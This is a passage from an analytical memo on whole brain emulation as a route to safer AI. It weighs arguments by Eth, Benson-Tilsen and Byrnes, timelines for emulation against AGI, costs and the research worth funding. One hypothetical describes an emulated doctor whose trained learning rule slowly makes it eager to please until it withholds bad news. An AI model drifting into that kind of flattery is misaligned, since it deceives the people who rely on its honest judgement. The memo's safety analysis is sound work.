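Eth therefore looks for a technology that would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, and proposes nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He argues that emulation developers need them because much of the brain's information processing happens at the nanoscale, and because slicing up a dead brain reveals its structure but not its activity. Developers of brain-inspired AI need only the general principles and can invent substitutes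 for details they don't know.

The probes would also help brain-inspired AI, but Eth thinks they could still make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first. Suppose that without probes it would arrive in 2050, emulation in 2053 and AI designed from scratch in 2070. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation would arrive a year earlier than brain-inspired AI. If designed AI were due in 2035 instead, probes would not change which came first. The danger is that probes could speed up brain-inspired AI enough to overtake designed AI, but not speed up emulation enough to overtake both. Eth considers this less likely because he expects emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive closer in time to each other than to designed AI.

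His argument depends on emulation needing such probes. Sandberg and Bostrom reject that claim and propose combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on living neurons, an approach most current plans follow. If those plans work, probes lose much of their special value for safety. The probes also don't exist yet, and AI is now advancing fast enough that the 2035 version of the example is more relevant than the 2070 one.

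### Benson-Tilsen's case against emulation research

In 2026 the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that research aimed at emulation is harmful by default because of what researchers would have to produce on the way. He still thinks a true human emulation would be well worth the risk, because it might help prevent other AI from killing everyone.

1. Researchers won't go from no emulation to a complete one in a single step. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so they will have many partial emulations first.
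2. Some of these will contain part of what makes human brains so capable. A partial emulation need not speak or think. Even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron could count.
3. AI developers will take the useful parts and combine them with their own methods. They don't need the parts that make people kind.
4. Emulation research therefore makes AI more powerful before it produces anyone trustworthy.

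On this view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be bad, and a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range. As on Eth's curve, the danger is in the middle. Eth wants to get through the dangerous period faster, while Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone should start the work.

He considers several ways around the problem. A secret project might complete an emulation without publishing anything, but he doubts that such a large, long project could avoid leaks. Researchers might try to copy a brain without understanding it, but a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which someone else could enlarge and train. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make the copy less human.

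They might also settle for a frozen emulation, which Benson-Tilsen thinks would be about as useful as a current language model. When a reader asked how long copies would have to behave like their originals to be useful in large teams, he guessed that two minutes would be too short, five to ten hours might be enough, and a month probably would be. Copies that stayed faithful for a month would need good update rules, which are among the things he least wants AI developers to have.

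Benson-Tilsen compares all this to AI safety research, which he believes has sped up AI without making it safe. Neuroscience offers less support, since he says few ideas have passed from brains to AI so far. He says this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to offer much. That may be right, but it makes his prediction hard to check before the harm is done. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But that estimate is for ordinary funding, and Benson-Tilsen worries most about a project that comes close to success.

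His argument also depends on AI developers still having something important to learn from brains. If they don't, partial emulations are less dangerous than he fears, but a complete emulation would also have fewer abilities that AI lacked and would be less able to protect anyone from AI.

### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

The best-developed reply concerns connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that it would help to make AI safe more than it would help to make AI powerful. ("X-risk" means the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.)

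Byrnes reasons from a theory that the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deeper in the brain, supply innate drives, including the ones behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If they understood the learning algorithms first, people might build powerful AI that learns as a brain does without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

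A wiring map suits this aim because it records the cortex after years of learning, which reveals little about how the learning works. By contrast, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits whose wiring directly helps explain what they do. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They complain that existing maps of brain fragments leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, which could suggest how to design better goals for AI.

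In a 2026 response to Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes agreed that a project to build true human emulations would probably do harm, but disagreed about mapping the brain. He doubts that a map of the whole brain would add much that AI developers could use, because thousands of small studies have already examined the cortex in detail. The deeper regions have a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers choose which to study first.

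Benson-Tilsen accepted that a project limited to wiring maps would not produce an emulation by itself, and was unsure whether it would speed up AI. But he distrusted arguments that justify risky AI research by promising a larger benefit to safety, because many people have made them and research funders have often failed to tell the good cases from the bad. He compared funders to buyers at a used-car lot who know it probably has a good car but can't tell which one, and so should shop elsewhere. Byrnes called this an overreaction. He said that speeding up AI should count heavily against a proposal but not always rule it out, and that each proposal should be judged on its merits.

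They also disagreed about whether understanding human drives would be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks research safe enough to share will probably miss the central problem, which is how a mind's values hold up as it becomes more intelligent and changes itself. Byrnes answered that each generation hands power to the next without solving that problem, and can only try to raise children with good dispositions. Benson-Tilsen replied that children share our values because they are human, and that a newly designed mind would not necessarily share them.

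Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon AGI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties and social pressure could delay it considerably. He would not shorten a 30-year pause by two years for a tiny improvement in the chance of solving alignment, though these numbers are only illustrative. Byrnes thinks a wait of more than 20 years is somewhat less likely than not and doubts that anyone can stop small-scale research everywhere, so he thinks work on alignment has to go ahead.

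Byrnes makes a good case for mapping the hypothalamus, but it does little to support building emulations first. An emulation also needs the rules for how the cortex learns, which he hopes will be discovered late. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he says that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-inspired AI. The best he hopes for is that complete human wiring maps are ready by then, so that emulation follows soon after brain-inspired AI.

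### What current groups want

Few groups working on brains today state the emulation-first strategy as their main purpose. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment* comes close, saying that emulation "holds the potential to advance our understanding of human nature" in a way that makes alignment possible. This hope rests on what people would learn from emulations and doesn't require putting emulations in charge of anything.

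Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has a more direct interest in emulation. Byrnes describes it as running two parallel projects, one to measure a connectome and one to simulate it. He supports the first and expects the second to run into problems. E11 Bio, which labels neurons with protein barcodes, hopes to make mapping whole mouse brains feasible in the coming years.

Other groups want to use the brain's methods to build AI. Benson-Tilsen quotes a neuroscientist at Flourish, a company with 500 million dollars in funding, who wants to collect data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. He says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. If either succeeds, brain-inspired AI could arrive without help from emulation projects. Benson-Tilsen concedes that once someone else had found the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project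 would have less left to reveal, and racing to finish one might make sense.

Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, began studying the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He now says he is "less certain" that emulation would help, given how fast AI is developing, and values it more as a tool for scientific discovery.

### Which would come first

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably be of a generic brain rather than a particular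 person's.

In 2014, the race between brain emulation and other advanced AI might have looked close. Bostrom cited a survey in which AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Experts were already divided on emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that in a survey about which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of participants at AGI conferences included emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

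AI has since moved much faster than brain emulation. By November 2026, AI systems had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and had settled many other open mathematical problems, while nobody had emulated even a worm. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. On that timeline, emulation would arrive a decade or more after AGI, even if Schons's optimistic schedule held.

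AI could help brain emulation arrive sooner. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains. Schons is more cautious, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require people to handle living or preserved tissue. The memo estimates how long the main steps would take after AGI arrived, if AI did all the intellectual work almost instantly.

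| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change, using cells grown in dishes | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature, and no amount of intelligence would remove that wait. Most steps also have to happen in order. The memo estimates a total of roughly six months if almost everything works the first time and developers spend around ten billion dollars on equipment. It describes more than a year as more realistic, and several years as possible. By then AGI would probably be much cheaper than emulations and better at almost every task, so developers would have little reason to wait for emulations unless someone forced them to.

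### What a long pause would change

An international agreement to stop AI development could give emulation time to catch up. If it began now, it would need to hold for more than 20 years on Schons's estimate, and perhaps for 70. If it began just after AGI arrived, a year or a few years might be enough, because AI could help with the research. But people would then have to trust that AI before they had any emulations to help them check it. Salamon and Shulman mention a version of this plan in which a partly controlled AGI makes emulations, which then build something more advanced.

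One of Benson-Tilsen's readers argued that funding emulation would be the safest option during a ban on AGI research. He replied that emulation research is itself AGI research. If a partial emulation revealed how the brain learns, someone could use the discovery to build AI in secret, which would make the ban harder to enforce. Governments could restrict access to the results, but they would then be relying on the kind of secrecy he thinks large projects can't maintain.

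The memo tries to calculate what spending on emulation today would be worth if a pause followed AGI. Suppose the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed in the time saved, and the probability of that is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT).

The gain from saving time is largest when the average pause lasts as long as the emulation takes to build. With T at 12 months, that makes h 1/12. The memo estimates that spending 100 million dollars before AGI would save about 0.3 months, which would raise the chance of finishing in time by at most 0.9 percentage points. It uses 0.3 percentage points as a more typical figure. It also guesses that there is a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful and countries agree to a pause, and that finishing in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by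 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 and 0.1 gives a reduction in that risk of about three in a million.

Most of these inputs are guesses. The memo gives emulations a 10 per cent chance of being useful, and someone who put it at 50 per cent would get a result five times higher. The calculation also assumes that AGI comes first and then makes most earlier research obsolete. If a pause began before AGI, people would have to do the slow work themselves, so an early start would matter more. Byrnes makes this point about wiring maps, which he thinks might take until 2040 or 2050 to produce and years more to interpret.

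## What each outcome would mean for the proposal

Some of the possible obstacles to brain emulation would stop a project with unlimited funds. Others would only make it slower or more expensive.

| Possible obstacle | Kind of resistance | Strength of the evidence | Could money or time remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical insight beyond any program | Uncomputable | Very weak | No |
| Infinitely precise synapses | Uncomputable | Very weak, because brains are noisy | No |
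| Undiscovered physics in microtubules | Uncomputable | No experiment has tested it | No |
| Quantum computation in neurons | Intractable on ordinary computers | Weak | Perhaps, with huge quantum computers |
| Chemistry inside each cell | Intractable today | Unsettled | Yes, over decades |
| Memory and data transfer between chips | Expensive today | Strong | Yes, and largely within reach |
| A person's wiring | Unmeasured | Certain at present | Yes, for billions of dollars or more |
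| Update rules | Unmeasured | Strong | Probably, but nobody knows the price |
| Conscious experience | A copy might lack it | Experts disagree | No known test would settle it |

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated that emulations were very unlikely to need quantum computers or analog hardware, but very likely to need to include signalling chemicals and ion channels that biologists had yet to discover. They called this a minor problem because modellers already handle similar ones. That was too optimistic, because work on the roundworm has shown that although adding a chemical to a program is easy, measuring what each one does is hard.

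### If a needed process is uncomputable

If human judgement depends on a process that no computer can approximate, digital emulation would fail on any budget. Better scans and faster computers would still leave that process out.

If computers could not simulate some process in the brain, the effect on digital AI would depend on what that process does. If all general intelligence required it, digital AI could never match people, and there would be less need for a safer alternative. That looks unlikely now that AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics. But the process might be necessary for something narrower, such as compassion. A digital AI could then plan, write software and persuade people without it, so the danger would remain even though brain emulation was no longer possible as a safer alternative.

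Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives another reason not to rely on such a limit. Penrose believes that the brain uses uncomputable quantum processes but still regards it as a physical mechanism, so Chalmers points out that engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. AI developers would have an easier job than people emulating brains, because they would only need the process to be useful, not to work as it does in a particular person.

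### Alternatives to digital emulation

One alternative would be a hybrid machine, in which an ordinary computer ran most of the emulation and a special device carried out the uncomputable step. Nobody could design the device today, since Penrose has given no equation for what it would do. The hybrid might also lack some of the main advantages of software, because every copy would need its own device and operators might be unable to save a copy's state and restart it for testing.

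Living neural tissue would use the right physics even if nobody understood that physics. But neurons grown in a dish don't have a trusted person's wiring, and nobody knows how to set trillions of synapses in living cells. The tissue would have to learn its values, so it would be closer to brain-inspired AI than to a copy of a person. It would also run at biological speed and might be able to suffer.

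Enhancing living people avoids these problems because it keeps the whole brain. Benson-Tilsen opposes emulation research but supports this route. In the comments on his essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he says neuroscience that might show how to raise human intelligence "seems great", though he doesn't see how brain–computer interfaces would do it. Byrnes replies that more intelligent people would be better at making AI safe but also better at making it powerful, which would leave the situation much the same. More intelligent people would still need time to think and experiments to learn from, so Byrnes wants slow research on AI safety to start now.

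Enhanced people might help humanity prepare for advanced AI, but they would probably not keep up with it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks people who want to match the speed of non-biological systems will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. If the brain relied on an uncomputable process, they could not do so by moving to an ordinary computer. Genetic enhancement would also be slow to start, because enhanced embryos would take about 20 years to become adult researchers.

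Developers could also give AI selected features of the brain without copying anyone. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, suggest working out what the brain's learning aims at, training AI on brain data, and using neuroscience methods to examine the inner workings of AI systems. They prefer this to copying a whole person because the copy would inherit human biases and favouritism. They say that copying even someone like Gandhi would raise hard questions about values and identity. These methods could work even if some other part of the brain were uncomputable. But they would not produce a person whom people already had reason to trust, so developers would still have to check the AI's values.

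### If emulation needs molecular or quantum detail

An emulation that had to track the proteins in every cell would be possible, but it would arrive late. The 2008 roadmap estimates that it would need 10^26 FLOP/s of computing power. If supercomputers kept tripling in speed every two years, it would take about 33 years before one machine could run such an emulation in real time. Developers who accepted a hundredth of human speed could start about eight years sooner.

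Quantum computation in the brain would be harder still to emulate. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain contains about 10^16 microtubules. If each stored one qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) and all of them worked together, an emulation would need a quantum computer with 10^16 qubits. If the quantum states stayed inside individual cells, it would need about 10^11 connected quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. The scanning methods currently planned would not work, because they don't record quantum states.

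If emulations ran slowly, much of their strategic benefit would be lost. In Salamon and Shulman's example of a project with a four-year lead, the time emulated researchers experience is four years multiplied by their speed.

| Speed compared with a living person | Four-year lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 4,000 years | 500 years |
| 5 times | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| The same | 4 years | 6 months |
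| One hundredth | about 15 days | about 2 days |

The speed in the bottom row is realistic for early emulations. The human-scale network of 2024 ran at about that speed, even though its neurons were far simpler than those in a molecular emulation would be. The table assumes that the emulations are ready when the lead begins. If building them took three of the four years, every figure in the middle column would fall by three-quarters.

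Running more copies would only partly make up for low speed. Over four years, a hundred copies running at a hundredth of human speed would gain four years of experience between them, but each would gain only about 15 days. They could give opinions on a hundred separate questions, but none could work through a long problem in which each step depended on the one before.

The problem would be even worse for testing. Testers would have to wait more than eight years, twice as long as the lead, to observe a copy through 30 days of its own life. The emulation-first strategy would therefore need a very long pause in AI development, both to build the emulations and to find out whether they were trustworthy.

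### If machine learning has to fill the gaps

Researchers may know which details matter but be unable to measure them in a human brain, most likely when those details are update rules. They could then train an artificial neural network to stand in for the missing part, adjusting it until the whole model worked.

Benson-Tilsen argues that every such repair weakens the reason to trust the copy. People would trust an emulation because its parts work as the original person's did, but a trained part may get good results in some other way. Many mechanisms could make an incomplete model function, and most would differ from the human one. It is easier to measure whether a model is useful than whether it is good. The project would also have shown AI developers how to turn part of a brain into a more capable AI.

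He imagines a copy that is just like a human over 30 seconds but slowly diverges because it learns by inhuman rules. Suppose the copy is of an honest doctor. If someone asks whether to tell a patient bad news, the copy answers as the doctor would have, because its answer comes from connections the scan recorded. But its trained learning rule responds a little too strongly to approval, so each conversation makes it 0.1 per cent more eager to please. Nobody would notice the change after one conversation. After 1,000 conversations, the copy would be 2.7 times as eager to please as the doctor, and it might have stopped giving patients bad news.

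Tests of individual parts might not catch this. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) explains that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation but respond unpredictably when something changes them all in the same way. A trained substitute could likewise match a real neuron in the laboratory but react differently to a stress hormone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says it is quite possible that an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane".

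The best reply is that emulators can use machine learning to find a few unknown numbers inside a structure they have measured, which is much safer than using it to come up with the mechanism itself. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They took their model's wiring from a connectome and set the unknown properties of its cells and synapses by training it to detect motion. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that such networks accurately predict real neurons' responses in dozens of experimental conditions, with only a handful of adjustable numbers. Training rewarded the model for detecting motion, not for resembling a fly, but the wiring limited how much its method could differ from the fly's.

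Beiran, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, compares artificial networks that have identical wiring but different cell properties, and finds that the wiring often fails to determine their activity. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, recordings from a small subset of the neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, find that other biological constraints improve a trained network's predictions of what happens when experimenters use light to interfere with neurons. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise expect an emulation that includes more of the brain's real mechanisms to cope better with situations that nobody adjusted it for.

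This reply is convincing for gaps in how neurons respond from moment to moment, but much weaker for update rules. Researchers can infer little from a wiring map about how the wiring will change. They can train a model of fly vision on detecting motion, but no such task would train a model to have a particular person's character. They would do better to fit update rules to measurements of real human neurons than to the copy's performance. Until they had good measurements, they could restart the copy often and give it only tasks shorter than the period over which they had tested it. That would make the copy safer but rule out the long research projects that the emulation-first strategy needs.

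### If neurons, synapses and known update rules are enough

If emulators needed only a map of the synapses, fairly simple neuron models and well-measured update rules, the plan would be feasible. Its value would then depend on when emulations arrived and who controlled them.

Even if brain emulations arrived before other advanced AI, there would be few of them. The memo assumes that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour, and forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of those could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, the emulations would together live through 400 years during a four-year lead, the same as 100 living researchers. The chips would cost about $28 billion over the four years. The researchers would cost $160 million, at $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each.

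The main advantage of emulations would therefore be that one trusted mind could spend 20 years on a problem in four calendar years. A project would not use them to get more work done for its money.

If AGI came first, emulations would have to compete with it. The memo calculates that the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and concludes that emulations would be worth having only for work that requires a human. For example, researchers might study an emulation to learn about human values. The memo argues that this is probably unnecessary, because language models already contain much information about human values and researchers can interview living people. But with an emulation, researchers could return to the moment before a decision, change one thing and see whether the decision changes, which they can't do with a living person. Such experiments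 might come too late to influence how people design AGI.

The risk of misuse depends partly on which technology matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a gradual change if computing power matures last, because emulations of larger and larger animals would give society time to adapt. If knowledge of how to turn a scan into a working model comes last, progress from simple animals to humans could be sudden, and small projects might achieve it. That knowledge is now further behind than computing power. However, scanning a human brain would probably take thousands of microscopes, which would be hard to hide and fairly easy for governments to regulate.

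Control would be harder after the scan, because the finished map would be compact enough to steal. Running it would still take thousands of chips, which would exclude most criminals but not governments or large companies. As chips improved, more groups could run a stolen mind.

Cheap copies are another concern. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer versions of the same person that differ in accuracy and price, and they recommend that the law require a minimum set of standard tests. Such tests would also matter for safety, because without them a company could simplify its copy of a respected scientist to save money and still rely on the scientist's reputation.

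### If nobody can tell whether the copy is conscious

This uncertainty could arise in any outcome where a copy works. Chalmers argues that machines that behaved as if they were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Likewise, a copy's usefulness and dangers would not depend on whether it was conscious.

The uncertainty would make testing more expensive, though. Developers who thought a copy might be conscious could promise never to delete it and suspend it after each test instead. At the memo's storage price of about 20 dollars per terabyte per month, keeping one 3.5-petabyte copy would cost about 70,000 dollars a month.

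| Test | Computing | Storage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies for 30 days each | 2.9 billion dollars | 7 million dollars a month |
| 2,500 copies for one hour each | 100 million dollars | 175 million dollars a month |

The promise would add little to the cost of the long test, but for the short test, storage would cost more than computing within a month. Developers could save money by storing only the differences between copies, but someone would still have to pay for storage indefinitely. It is unclear whether suspending a person forever is much better than deleting them. If developers ran fewer tests out of concern for the copies, they would know less about whether the copies were safe.

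Uncertainty could also affect who volunteers. Scanning would kill the original person, so anyone who doubted the copy would be conscious might see volunteering as suicide. Most volunteers would probably be people who were already dying or felt sure they would survive as software. That would make it harder to follow Eth's advice to copy people from diverse cultures.

### Findings that would change the outlook

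| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A model built from complete measurements of a worm behaves and learns like the worm | Neurons, synapses and measured update rules may be enough |
| Models predict behaviour well only when they track proteins inside cells | Emulation needs molecular detail and will arrive late |
| Entangled particles in different neurons affect an animal's behaviour | An emulation may need a quantum computer |
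| Models with trained parts pass their first tests but diverge as they learn | Machine learning is not a safe way to fill the gaps |
| Models keep failing despite better measurements and finer detail | Some process may be uncomputable |

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that repeated, otherwise unexplained failure would be some evidence of an uncomputable process. They add that a clear example of a mental ability beyond any Turing machine would rule out digital emulation. Both would be hard to establish, because failed models usually have more ordinary explanations, such as a chemical missing from the model, and a computer could also produce any finite record of what a person does. People should therefore conclude that a process is uncomputable only after testing the other explanations.

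Success would be more informative. If an emulated mouse remembered its old maze and learned a new one as quickly as its living littermates, that would be strong evidence that mammalian memory and learning require nothing uncomputable.

### Research worth funding under several outcomes

The safest investment is detailed work on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy: researchers would measure the wiring, activity and molecules of the same individual worms, fish or flies, then find out which details a model needs. This work would be useful under every outcome because it would help show which one is true. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, calls the study of a small worm the "most scientifically grounded and promising path" to emulation. AI developers would probably also learn less about human intelligence from a worm's learning rules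 than from those of the human cortex.

Better tests are also worth investing in. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation, and they want tests that cover behaviour and responses to interference as well as predictions of brain activity. Such tests would help scientists recognise a good model and would make it harder for companies to exaggerate their results.

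A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would cost more. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 to $300 million for the images and $7 to $21 billion for human checking. If software cut the checking 80-fold, as PATHFINDER does in Google's tests, the checking would cost about $90 to $260 million. The map would be a step towards emulation if emulation is possible. If it isn't, the map could still help researchers understand the innate drives that Byrnes hopes to use in making AI safe.

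Whether to fund research on update rules in the human cortex is a harder decision. A faithful human copy depends on these rules, but they are also what Benson-Tilsen least wants AI developers to learn. Salamon and Shulman thought that understanding how neurons compute was the most likely bottleneck for emulation and that more funding could help, but they warned that progress would also speed up brain-like AI. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has little reason to fund this research, because emulation would probably arrive too late. The case for funding it is stronger for someone who expects a long pause in AI development and trusts governments to keep the results secret.

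Tests of quantum theories matter mainly for one unlikely outcome, but some, such as repeating the rat anaesthesia experiment with a proper control group, would cost very little compared with mapping a mouse brain. Human scanning projects should wait until a mouse emulation has worked.
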